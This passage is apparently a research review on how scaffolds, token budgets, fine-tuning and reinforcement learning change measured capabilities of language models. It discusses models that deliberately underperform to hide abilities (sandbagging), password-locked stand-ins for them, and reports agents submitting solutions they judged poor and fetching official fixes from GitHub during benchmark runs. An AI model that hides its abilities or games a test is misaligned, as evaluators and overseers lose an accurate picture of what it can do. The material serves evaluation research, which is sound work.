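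Capture-the-flag tests, in which a contestant must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system, provide some of the clearest examples of first estimates that were too low. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the benchmark's original paper, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. A later agent with specially designed interactive tools solved 72 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues then solved 81 of 85 with a fairly plain agent, after removing 15 tasks that were broken or needed unavailable resources.

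Those figures mix different models and task lists, but the same paper allows a fairer comparison. With the original ten-step method, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt per task and 43 in ten. In the new scaffold, where GPT-4o did all the planning itself, it solved 79 in five attempts per task. So the new scaffold almost doubled the number of tasks solved, with half as many attempts. The new agent wrote down a thought before each action, saw its full history, had more software installed and could take 30 steps.

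No single change accounts for the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues removed one component at a time from their best agent, it solved eight fewer tasks without the stricter output format, four fewer with only ten steps and three fewer without the extra software. Some of the success may come from memory, because the agent could submit nine correct flags when told to answer without solving the tasks. But seven of those tasks looked easy enough to solve in a step or two anyway, and GPT-4o had the same memory under both scaffolds.

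Changes to the agent also raised scores on other security tests. Google's Project Zero redesigned the agent and raised scores on two of Meta's test categories from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that a different framework increased the number of InterCode tasks solved from 39 to 73 out of 100.

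A more recent case is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computational results of published scientific papers. Its organisers first tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, and it scored 42%, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With a general-purpose scaffold, it scored only 33%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, and it scored 78%, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Code*. The organisers also corrected some grading errors by hand, and declared the benchmark solved about a week after publishing their first result, as they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

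These cases show how wrong a first score can be, but they are poor evidence of how often first scores are that wrong, because a researcher who tries five scaffolds and gains nothing usually has no result to announce.

### Rival scaffolds for recent models

METR published one of those null results in February 2026. Critics had asked whether METR's measurements understated what current models can do, because it tested them with its own general scaffolds instead of the products that developers had optimised for their models. METR therefore compared its scaffolds with those products by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

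METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and METR's own Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each step, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. METR resampled its data many times to see how stable each comparison was. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

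The logs show possible reasons why the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its to-do list, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. Both products mostly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without a user. METR also noted that its connection to the two products was still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that product.

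Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench but made no measurable difference on METR's tasks. This may be because the scaffolds it replaced differed in quality. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that ReAct suited Opus 4.5 better than Triframe did, so METR's comparison started from a good scaffold, whereas the first CORE-Bench scaffold evidently worked poorly with the model.

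Results can also differ between two runs of the same scaffold, so a difference between scaffolds should be compared with that variation. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. The agents had to repair real software in tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

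With only 45 tasks, such a test detects a difference of a dozen points about half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. On those, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. In the largest exception, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit the output limit. On the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

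Scaffolds mattered more for software repair two years ago than they do now. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best external agents beat a simple ReAct agent by almost 40% in late 2024, and the gap has since shown signs of closing. Choosing the best of many external agents somewhat overstates their advantage, and the gap can only be small when scores are near the top of a benchmark. But developers have also trained models heavily on this kind of work, so the models may need less support from the scaffold.

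Differences between scaffolds remain large on GAIA, a set of assistant questions that require browsing, calculation and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered its predictions and tested five models in three scaffolds: ReAct; a design with a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that plans first and then acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by no more than 6 points across scaffolds at either difficulty level. Published scores for two models tested in different scaffolds can therefore differ widely because of the scaffolds alone.

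The loop explains only part of the 28 points for Opus. ReAct had a different web browser and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools could account for most of the gap. The figure also excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may make a separate planning step more valuable than usual.

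### Token budgets

METR's 2024 agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens, but by late 2025 some models could make use of a hundred times as many. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on private cybersecurity tasks, run with the security company Irregular. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. The average run at the full budget cost about $10, so cost alone hardly explains why testers had set lower limits.

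The benefit depends strongly on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could also summarise their earlier work and submit repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
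| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, and in half of the runs the model learned after each submission whether it was right. The gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, so some of the gain resembles the repeated guessing discussed earlier.

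A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long takes between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. On AISI's security tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models completed tasks that take humans about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A forecast based on scores at the lower limit would have underestimated both the current level and the trend.

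Larger token budgets don't help every agent. METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. A joint international test, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found that a substantially larger budget gave one model negligible gains on a security benchmark. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. It also found that, beyond some point, starting a new attempt helped more than continuing the old one.

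Scaffolds also differ widely in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds. Their pass rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens they used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Under a tight token limit, an inefficient scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

### Whether weaker or stronger models gain more

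A simple calculation shows why the evidence on this question conflicts. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one uncorrected error ruins it, and a good scaffold lets the model repair half of its errors.

| Success per step | Task success without repairs | Task success with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 12% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

The middle model gains the most. On a 200-step task, though, the model with 99% success per step would go from 13% to 37%, while the other two would stay near zero. Longer tasks shift the largest gain towards stronger models. Real scaffolds won't repair the same share of errors for every model, but the general pattern does not depend on the exact share.

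Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In leaderboard results for software repair, the OpenHands scaffold added 13.6 points over a minimal one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests with DeepSeek models, a complex scaffold helped the weakest model little, the middle ones more and the strongest hardly at all. On ProgramBench, where tasks take far more work, only the newest models consistently benefited from the complex scaffold. Its advantage also shrank from 6 to 2.7 points across the Qwen series, but this is little evidence of a trend, since Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores varied by up to 6 points across ten reruns of the same set-up.

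The evidence does not support a general rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve, as Starace had predicted. Among the three Claude models, excluding faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on easy questions fell from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On hard questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven scaffolds, finds that stronger models varied less across scaffolds on one measure (a correlation of −0.73), but that model strength and variation were hardly related on the share of tasks solved completely (+0.16). Wang and Huang could not determine the direction of the relationship for their small models.

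### When scaffolding moves a threshold

The largest shifts come from removing an obstacle that stops nearly every run. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It had been using all its tokens before it wrote anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62 runs. A forecaster who saw only the first result would have placed the model below the threshold for these tasks.

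Obstacles like this are more common in small models. Wang and Huang's scaffold contains a rule that stops a model from making the same call over and over. Removing this rule lowered the 0.75-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model produced no files on 8 of the 18 tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested lightweight coding models in six scaffolds, and Wang and Huang report that its largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 44 points.

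Scaffolding adds little once the model can already act, see the results and finish within its budget, as on METR's tasks in 2026 and in most of Liu and Han's comparisons. It also adds little when the model fails at nearly every step, because the model has almost no ability for tools to improve. The GPT-4 base model was close to that point, and post-training improved it far more than METR's later tools improved the post-trained model. Before treating a score near zero as a lack of ability, testers should read the logs to see whether the agent issued valid commands and had tokens left when it stopped. Converting a gain from tools into an equivalent amount of training compute requires a separate calculation.

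A higher score with a scaffold can also come from outside the model. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the official repair from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an AI system designed scaffolds that helped GPT-5.4-mini outscore the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on four benchmarks. The small model scored 100% on the one benchmark whose questions follow an explicit shortcut that a scaffold can exploit every time. The scaffold supplied part of the reasoning there, so the score is a poor guide to what the small model could do on tasks for which no one has worked out the method.

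## Converting elicitation gains into equivalent training compute

Points on different benchmarks are not equivalent, so the 28 points that a different scaffold added for one model on GAIA cannot be directly compared with the 39 points that written reasoning added for another on GSM8K. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as a common unit. It defines an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to improve the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques for which this gain could be estimated had a gain of more than fivefold, and some had more than twentyfold. These estimates are for models from 2020 to 2023 and apply poorly to models whose developers use the same techniques before release.

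### The calculation

The tester takes a model trained with compute C, adds the enhancement and measures the score. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute with which an unenhanced model would reach the same score. Then

gain = C′ / C

Ideally, both models belong to the same family, and their developers divide each compute budget optimally between parameters and data. The extra compute goes into ordinary pretraining, not task-specific training.

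Testers rarely have an unenhanced model whose score exactly matches the enhanced model's. If a small enhanced model beats a larger unenhanced one, the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller's is a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model would need still more compute to match the smaller one. Testers who have unenhanced scores at three or more model sizes can instead fit a curve to them and read C′ from it.

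Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how the lower bound works. Its developers started from the open model GPT-J and fine-tuned it on web text to which they had added calls to a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. *Toolformer* (2023) compares it with two much larger models that had no tools:

| | GPT-J | Toolformer | OPT 66B | GPT-3 175B |
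|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA (general questions) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on facts, arithmetic and dates, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 20 for those tasks. On general questions, Toolformer beat only OPT, which gives a lower bound of 7. Access to a translator did not consistently improve its answers to questions in other languages, so the gain there was about 1. Fine-tuning GPT-J to produce Toolformer took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.1% of GPT-J's pretraining compute.

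The bound of 20 is less reliable than the calculation makes it look. The three base models come from different developers, and OPT scored below GPT-J on three of the four benchmarks in the table despite using seven times the compute. On ASDiv, Toolformer scored 14.8 with its tools switched off, slightly more than GPT-3, so some of the gain came from training on worked calculations. The method hardly applies to Dateset, because many of its questions, such as which weekday it was 30 days ago, require today's date, which more pretraining cannot supply.

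### Gains and costs by type of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives examples of each, with the one-time compute as a share of pretraining compute and the running compute as a multiple of what the plain model needs for an answer.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
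|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser for answering questions (WebGPT) | over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on some other tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Written reasoning | about 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
| Agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | over 10 on programming | none | 80 |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
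| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on human preference, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, though Minerva was an exception. Enhancements that needed no fine-tuning often increased the compute required for each use. In one programming experiment, a model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand attempts, a gain equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold. Generating that many attempts is far more practical than a pretraining run for someone who needs a single answer, but not for a company that serves millions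 of users.

The largest figure also needs the most caution. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's replies, but its developers had trained it to earn exactly those preferences.

### What the gain means for a point of emergence

An enhancement with a constant gain of G shifts the whole curve to the left on a graph with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. An ability that appears at 10²³ FLOP without the enhancement appears at 10²³/G FLOP with it. The 17-fold shift on MMLU after fine-tuning is such a ratio, measured at the threshold where the ability appears.

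In practice the gain varies with scale. In the invented example from the start, prompted scores rose by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²² FLOP, so the same fine-tuning has a different gain for each model:

| Compute of the fine-tuned model (FLOP) | Its score | Compute for the same score by prompting (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 37% | 4 × 10²² | 40 |
| 10²² | 49% | 1.6 × 10²³ | 16 |
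| 10²³ | 61% | 6.3 × 10²³ | 6 |
| 10²⁴ | 73% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowers the emergence threshold by a factor of 100, but a tester who examined only the largest model would report a gain of 2.5. Dividing the prompted threshold by 2.5 would put the fine-tuned threshold at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 40 times too high.

Other enhancements help large models more. Toolformer repeated its training on four smaller models and found that most tools began to help at about 775 million parameters, though the search engine was easier to use and helped smaller models too. Below that size, the other tools had a gain of about 1, equivalent to no extra training compute. Written reasoning followed a similar pattern in 2022, so a gain measured on a large model may be absent in a small one.

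*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of pretraining methods, treats the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with compute C. This suits thresholds better than a constant gain would, because C can be set to the compute at which the old method's performance rises above chance.

Neither form lets a forecaster predict a prompted threshold that no model has reached, because finding C′ requires unenhanced models that already score above chance. If every available model fails when prompted, the tester knows only that the gain exceeds the ratio of the largest failing model's training compute to that of the smallest model that succeeds with the enhancement. This lower bound helps describe how much elicitation mattered, but a forecast still requires something like the emergence law.

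### Where the conversion breaks down

A huge gain can mean that pretraining helps little on a task rather than that the enhancement helps a lot. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat the unenhanced PaLM 540B on MATH, a gain of over 67-fold. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores and extended it, which gave a gain of 1,700-fold, or 1.2 million-fold with majority voting over many answers. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. The ratio is meaningless if unenhanced scores fall with scale.

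Minerva also shows why gains from separate enhancements do not simply multiply. Adding voting to fine-tuning raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 5 to 12 on the science questions in MMLU, but raised it about 700-fold on MATH. Voting therefore has no fixed factor that one could apply to another model. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from stacking several enhancements on one task, but few papers had tested enhancements both separately and together.

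The choice of baseline matters as much. The estimate of 9 for written reasoning comes from PaLM, whose developers trained the 540-billion-parameter model on no more text than the small ones. With more text, the large model would have been stronger and the estimated gain from written reasoning smaller. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models and got only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, they got 0.05 because, without written steps, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Written steps still raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The new benchmarks were mostly less mathematical than the old ones, which probably also lowered the estimates.

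Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments, and those papers' authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought that the estimates together gave a fair picture. Combining estimates partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct for selective reporting, which pushes most of the estimates upwards.

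### Attempts to forecast the gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how quickly the total gain was growing. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a stolen or openly released model might become as outsiders improved it. They marked down each published gain to suit an "average task" and guessed how well the techniques combine. They then sorted the totals for the five types from largest to smallest and combined them as

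total = G₁ · G₂^0.6 · G₃^0.36 · G₄^0.216 · G₅^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. With the late-2023 totals of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, the formula gives about 45,000. Multiplying the totals together would give over 800 million, so the result depends heavily on the factor of 0.6, which was chosen by judgement.

Their central estimate was that the total gain grows tenfold a year. Changing the constant from 0.6 to 0.3 lowered this to about fourfold, and changing it to 0.8 raised it to about fortyfold. They also expected the gain for any one model to have a ceiling, since no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended tracking raw performance instead, and Lifland, in his 2025 notes *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, advises taking the tenfold figure "very lightly".

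Later estimates mostly measure how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, without separating improvements in pretraining from those in post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimated a sixfold fall each year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about threefold in older work on pretraining alone. Post-training may account for much of the difference, but the two estimates also cover different years and models, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of post-training.

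### Reasoning training and the old figures

Reasoning training is the largest of the newer enhancements that have been estimated separately. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models on hard science questions and concluded that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimated multipliers ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

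Part of this gain comes from longer answers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about three from each. This estimate assumes that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Earlier estimates of the compute needed after pretraining no longer hold for reasoning training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pretraining. A tenfold gain is still large relative to 20% more compute, but most outsiders don't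 have enough compute for training on this scale.

Experiments show that the exchange rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute is not constant. Shen and colleagues divided fixed compute budgets between the two. Small budgets were best spent mostly on pretraining, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. More pretraining could still be better for success within 16 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included some hard problems, but not many.

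The value of post-training depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given pretraining compute. Base models were close to that level on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on hard maths and instruction following. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score at 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better and longer pretraining contributed to both rises, so they are not pure elicitation gains.

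The 2023 estimates remain a rough guide to the difference between a base model and a finished one, but they are unsuitable for current releases. Developers now build in instruction following, tool use and written reasoning, so the baseline model already has most of what the review counted as a gain. The estimates for reasoning training don't solve this problem, because they compare a finished model with its predecessor, while a safety tester needs to know how much an outsider could still add to the newer model.

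## Revealed or taught: tests with hidden abilities and evidence from inside models

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have had the ability all along or may have just learned it. The difference matters for forecasting because anyone with access to the weights can bring out an existing ability with little data and compute, while teaching a new one takes more. Before fine-tuning, a model that lacks an ability and one that has it but doesn't show it can both score at chance. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by testing how few examples are enough, whether the gain carries over to other tasks, whether the model ever succeeds in many attempts, and what changes inside the network. When researchers had deliberately hidden an ability, a few good examples usually brought it back. The evidence on reinforcement learning is less settled. Short runs mostly make rare successes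 common, and longer runs may add new abilities.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, removed the uncertainty by hiding abilities on purpose. They count a model as possessing an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French-English dictionary when the task is to translate French words. An ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that works.

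To build such a model, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained one to copy a strong model's answers when a password appeared before and after the problem, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one was a Pythia model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning the locked model without the password. They could measure how much there was to recover by supplying the password.

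Greenblatt and colleagues tested programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU. On the first three, which require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. They suggest that a letter gives the model much less information about the desired behaviour than a full solution does, and is easier to memorise. Snell and colleagues also needed a few hundred examples to move the MMLU threshold in OpenLLaMA. The similar numbers may reflect the answer format, so they don't show that OpenLLaMA's ability was hidden in the same way.

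After training on good demonstrations, the locked models performed nearly as well as they did with the password on every task except explaining code. On that task, a large gap remained after training on reference explanations, but training on the strong model's explanations closed it. The ability was present in both cases, but the reference explanations were probably harder for the model to imitate.

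Fine-tuning also restored performance on kinds of problems that were not in the training examples. After fine-tuning on 512 problems from one area of mathematics or one difficulty level, the models did as well on the other areas or levels as if they had trained on all of them. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one also helped unlock the other. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject. Most of these results held even when each area had its own password, although those separate locks worked less well to begin with.

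This carry-over is hard to explain as teaching, because biology questions contain little that would help with law. However, it may partly result from how the researchers built the models. Locking trains a model to distinguish good answers from bad ones in general, and a little fine-tuning can then switch it to good answers in every subject. Abilities that a model learns in ordinary pretraining can't necessarily be switched on together like this.

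### Poor demonstrations and rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older model that often gave wrong answers. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but remained well below their own performance with the password, and more demonstrations of this quality did not close the gap. A tester who relied on demonstrations from a weak model would underestimate the locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

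Sometimes testers can't write good answers but can recognise them. For these cases, the researchers tried several forms of reinforcement learning, including expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers. After up to 50 rounds, the models had regained most of their hidden performance on programming and code explanations.

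Reinforcement learning worked much less well on competition mathematics when the locked model imitated the small Pythia model. Pythia almost never solves these problems, so the locked model produced too few correct answers to reinforce. Yet the locked model could solve many of them when it saw the password. A lack of improvement after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

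### Hidden on purpose or merely unexpressed

A password lock may depend on a simple rule inside the network, while a model's natural failure to show an ability can depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also recently trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the good behaviour easier to bring back. They concluded that their results are less informative about accidental failures than about models that underperform deliberately.

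Even as stand-ins for models that underperform deliberately, password-locked models may be too easy to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes exercises in detecting models that hide their abilities, cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired or their own reasoning about the situation. All the underperforming models in those exercises came from one Llama model, so the exercises don't show how large the difference is.

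Greenblatt and colleagues checked one version of this concern with small models of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a sequence of simple functions to a short list of numbers. Some models learned the task normally and were locked afterwards, while others had the lock in their training data from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

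An OpenLLaMA checkpoint below the MMLU threshold differs from both groups because no one had trained it to do the task well. It may have stored a fact without having learned to answer by choosing a letter. The password experiments show that fine-tuning on a few good examples is a sensitive test for an ability that is already complete, but they can't show that every ability that appears after a few hundred examples was complete beforehand.

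### Counting the information a model absorbs

The number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because some examples are more informative than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits. Just before the model trains on an example, they record how badly it predicts the answer, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

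Excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the training answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new examples, and the result is close to zero.

In an invented example, two models start at chance on four-option questions, with a loss of two bits per question, and both end at one bit. The first model's loss drops to one bit after ten questions and stays there, so its excess is 10 bits. The second model improves steadily over 10,000 questions. Its loss averages 1.5 bits, half a bit above its final level, so its excess is 5,000 bits. Both reach the same final score, but the second model absorbed 500 times as much information. This suggests that training brought out an ability the first model already had, but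 taught the second model a new one.

Donoway and colleagues report that the information gained per example falls from the start when training brings out an existing ability. When training teaches a new ability, the gain per example can rise at first, because some tasks have several parts and the model can't do well until it has learned most of them. They found these patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and other models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

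The researchers also ran a more direct test by changing what the model knew beforehand. When they first taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with symbols, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is already there.

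The measure can mislead on multiple-choice tests. A model usually learns the answer format quickly, which can look like elicitation even if the rest of the task is new to it. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it. This doesn't help on MMLU, where the answer is a letter and choosing a letter is itself part of the format.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

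A model that never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts probably can't solve it, while one that succeeds occasionally has some ability that training can strengthen. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea to test reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They compared models' pass@k scores before and after this training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model.

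The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and visual mathematics problems.

The curves can cross. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

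| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The training is very useful to someone who needs an answer on the first attempt. But it has not enabled the model to solve any new problems, and the model can no longer solve some that it could before.

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so lucky guesses could produce such a crossing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

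Yue and colleagues then tested whether the original model might have written the trained model's solutions. The original model predicted these solutions about as well as its own most typical answers, though this check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. On a larger set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that it had learned new ways of solving problems from DeepSeek-R1.

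Part of the trained models' disadvantage comes from their tendency to repeat similar answers. When Yue and colleagues made the sampling more random to compensate, the trained model improved slightly but stayed behind. In another experiment, further training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26% to 43%, but the score with 256 attempts fell. The training seems to have made some solutions more likely at the expense of others.

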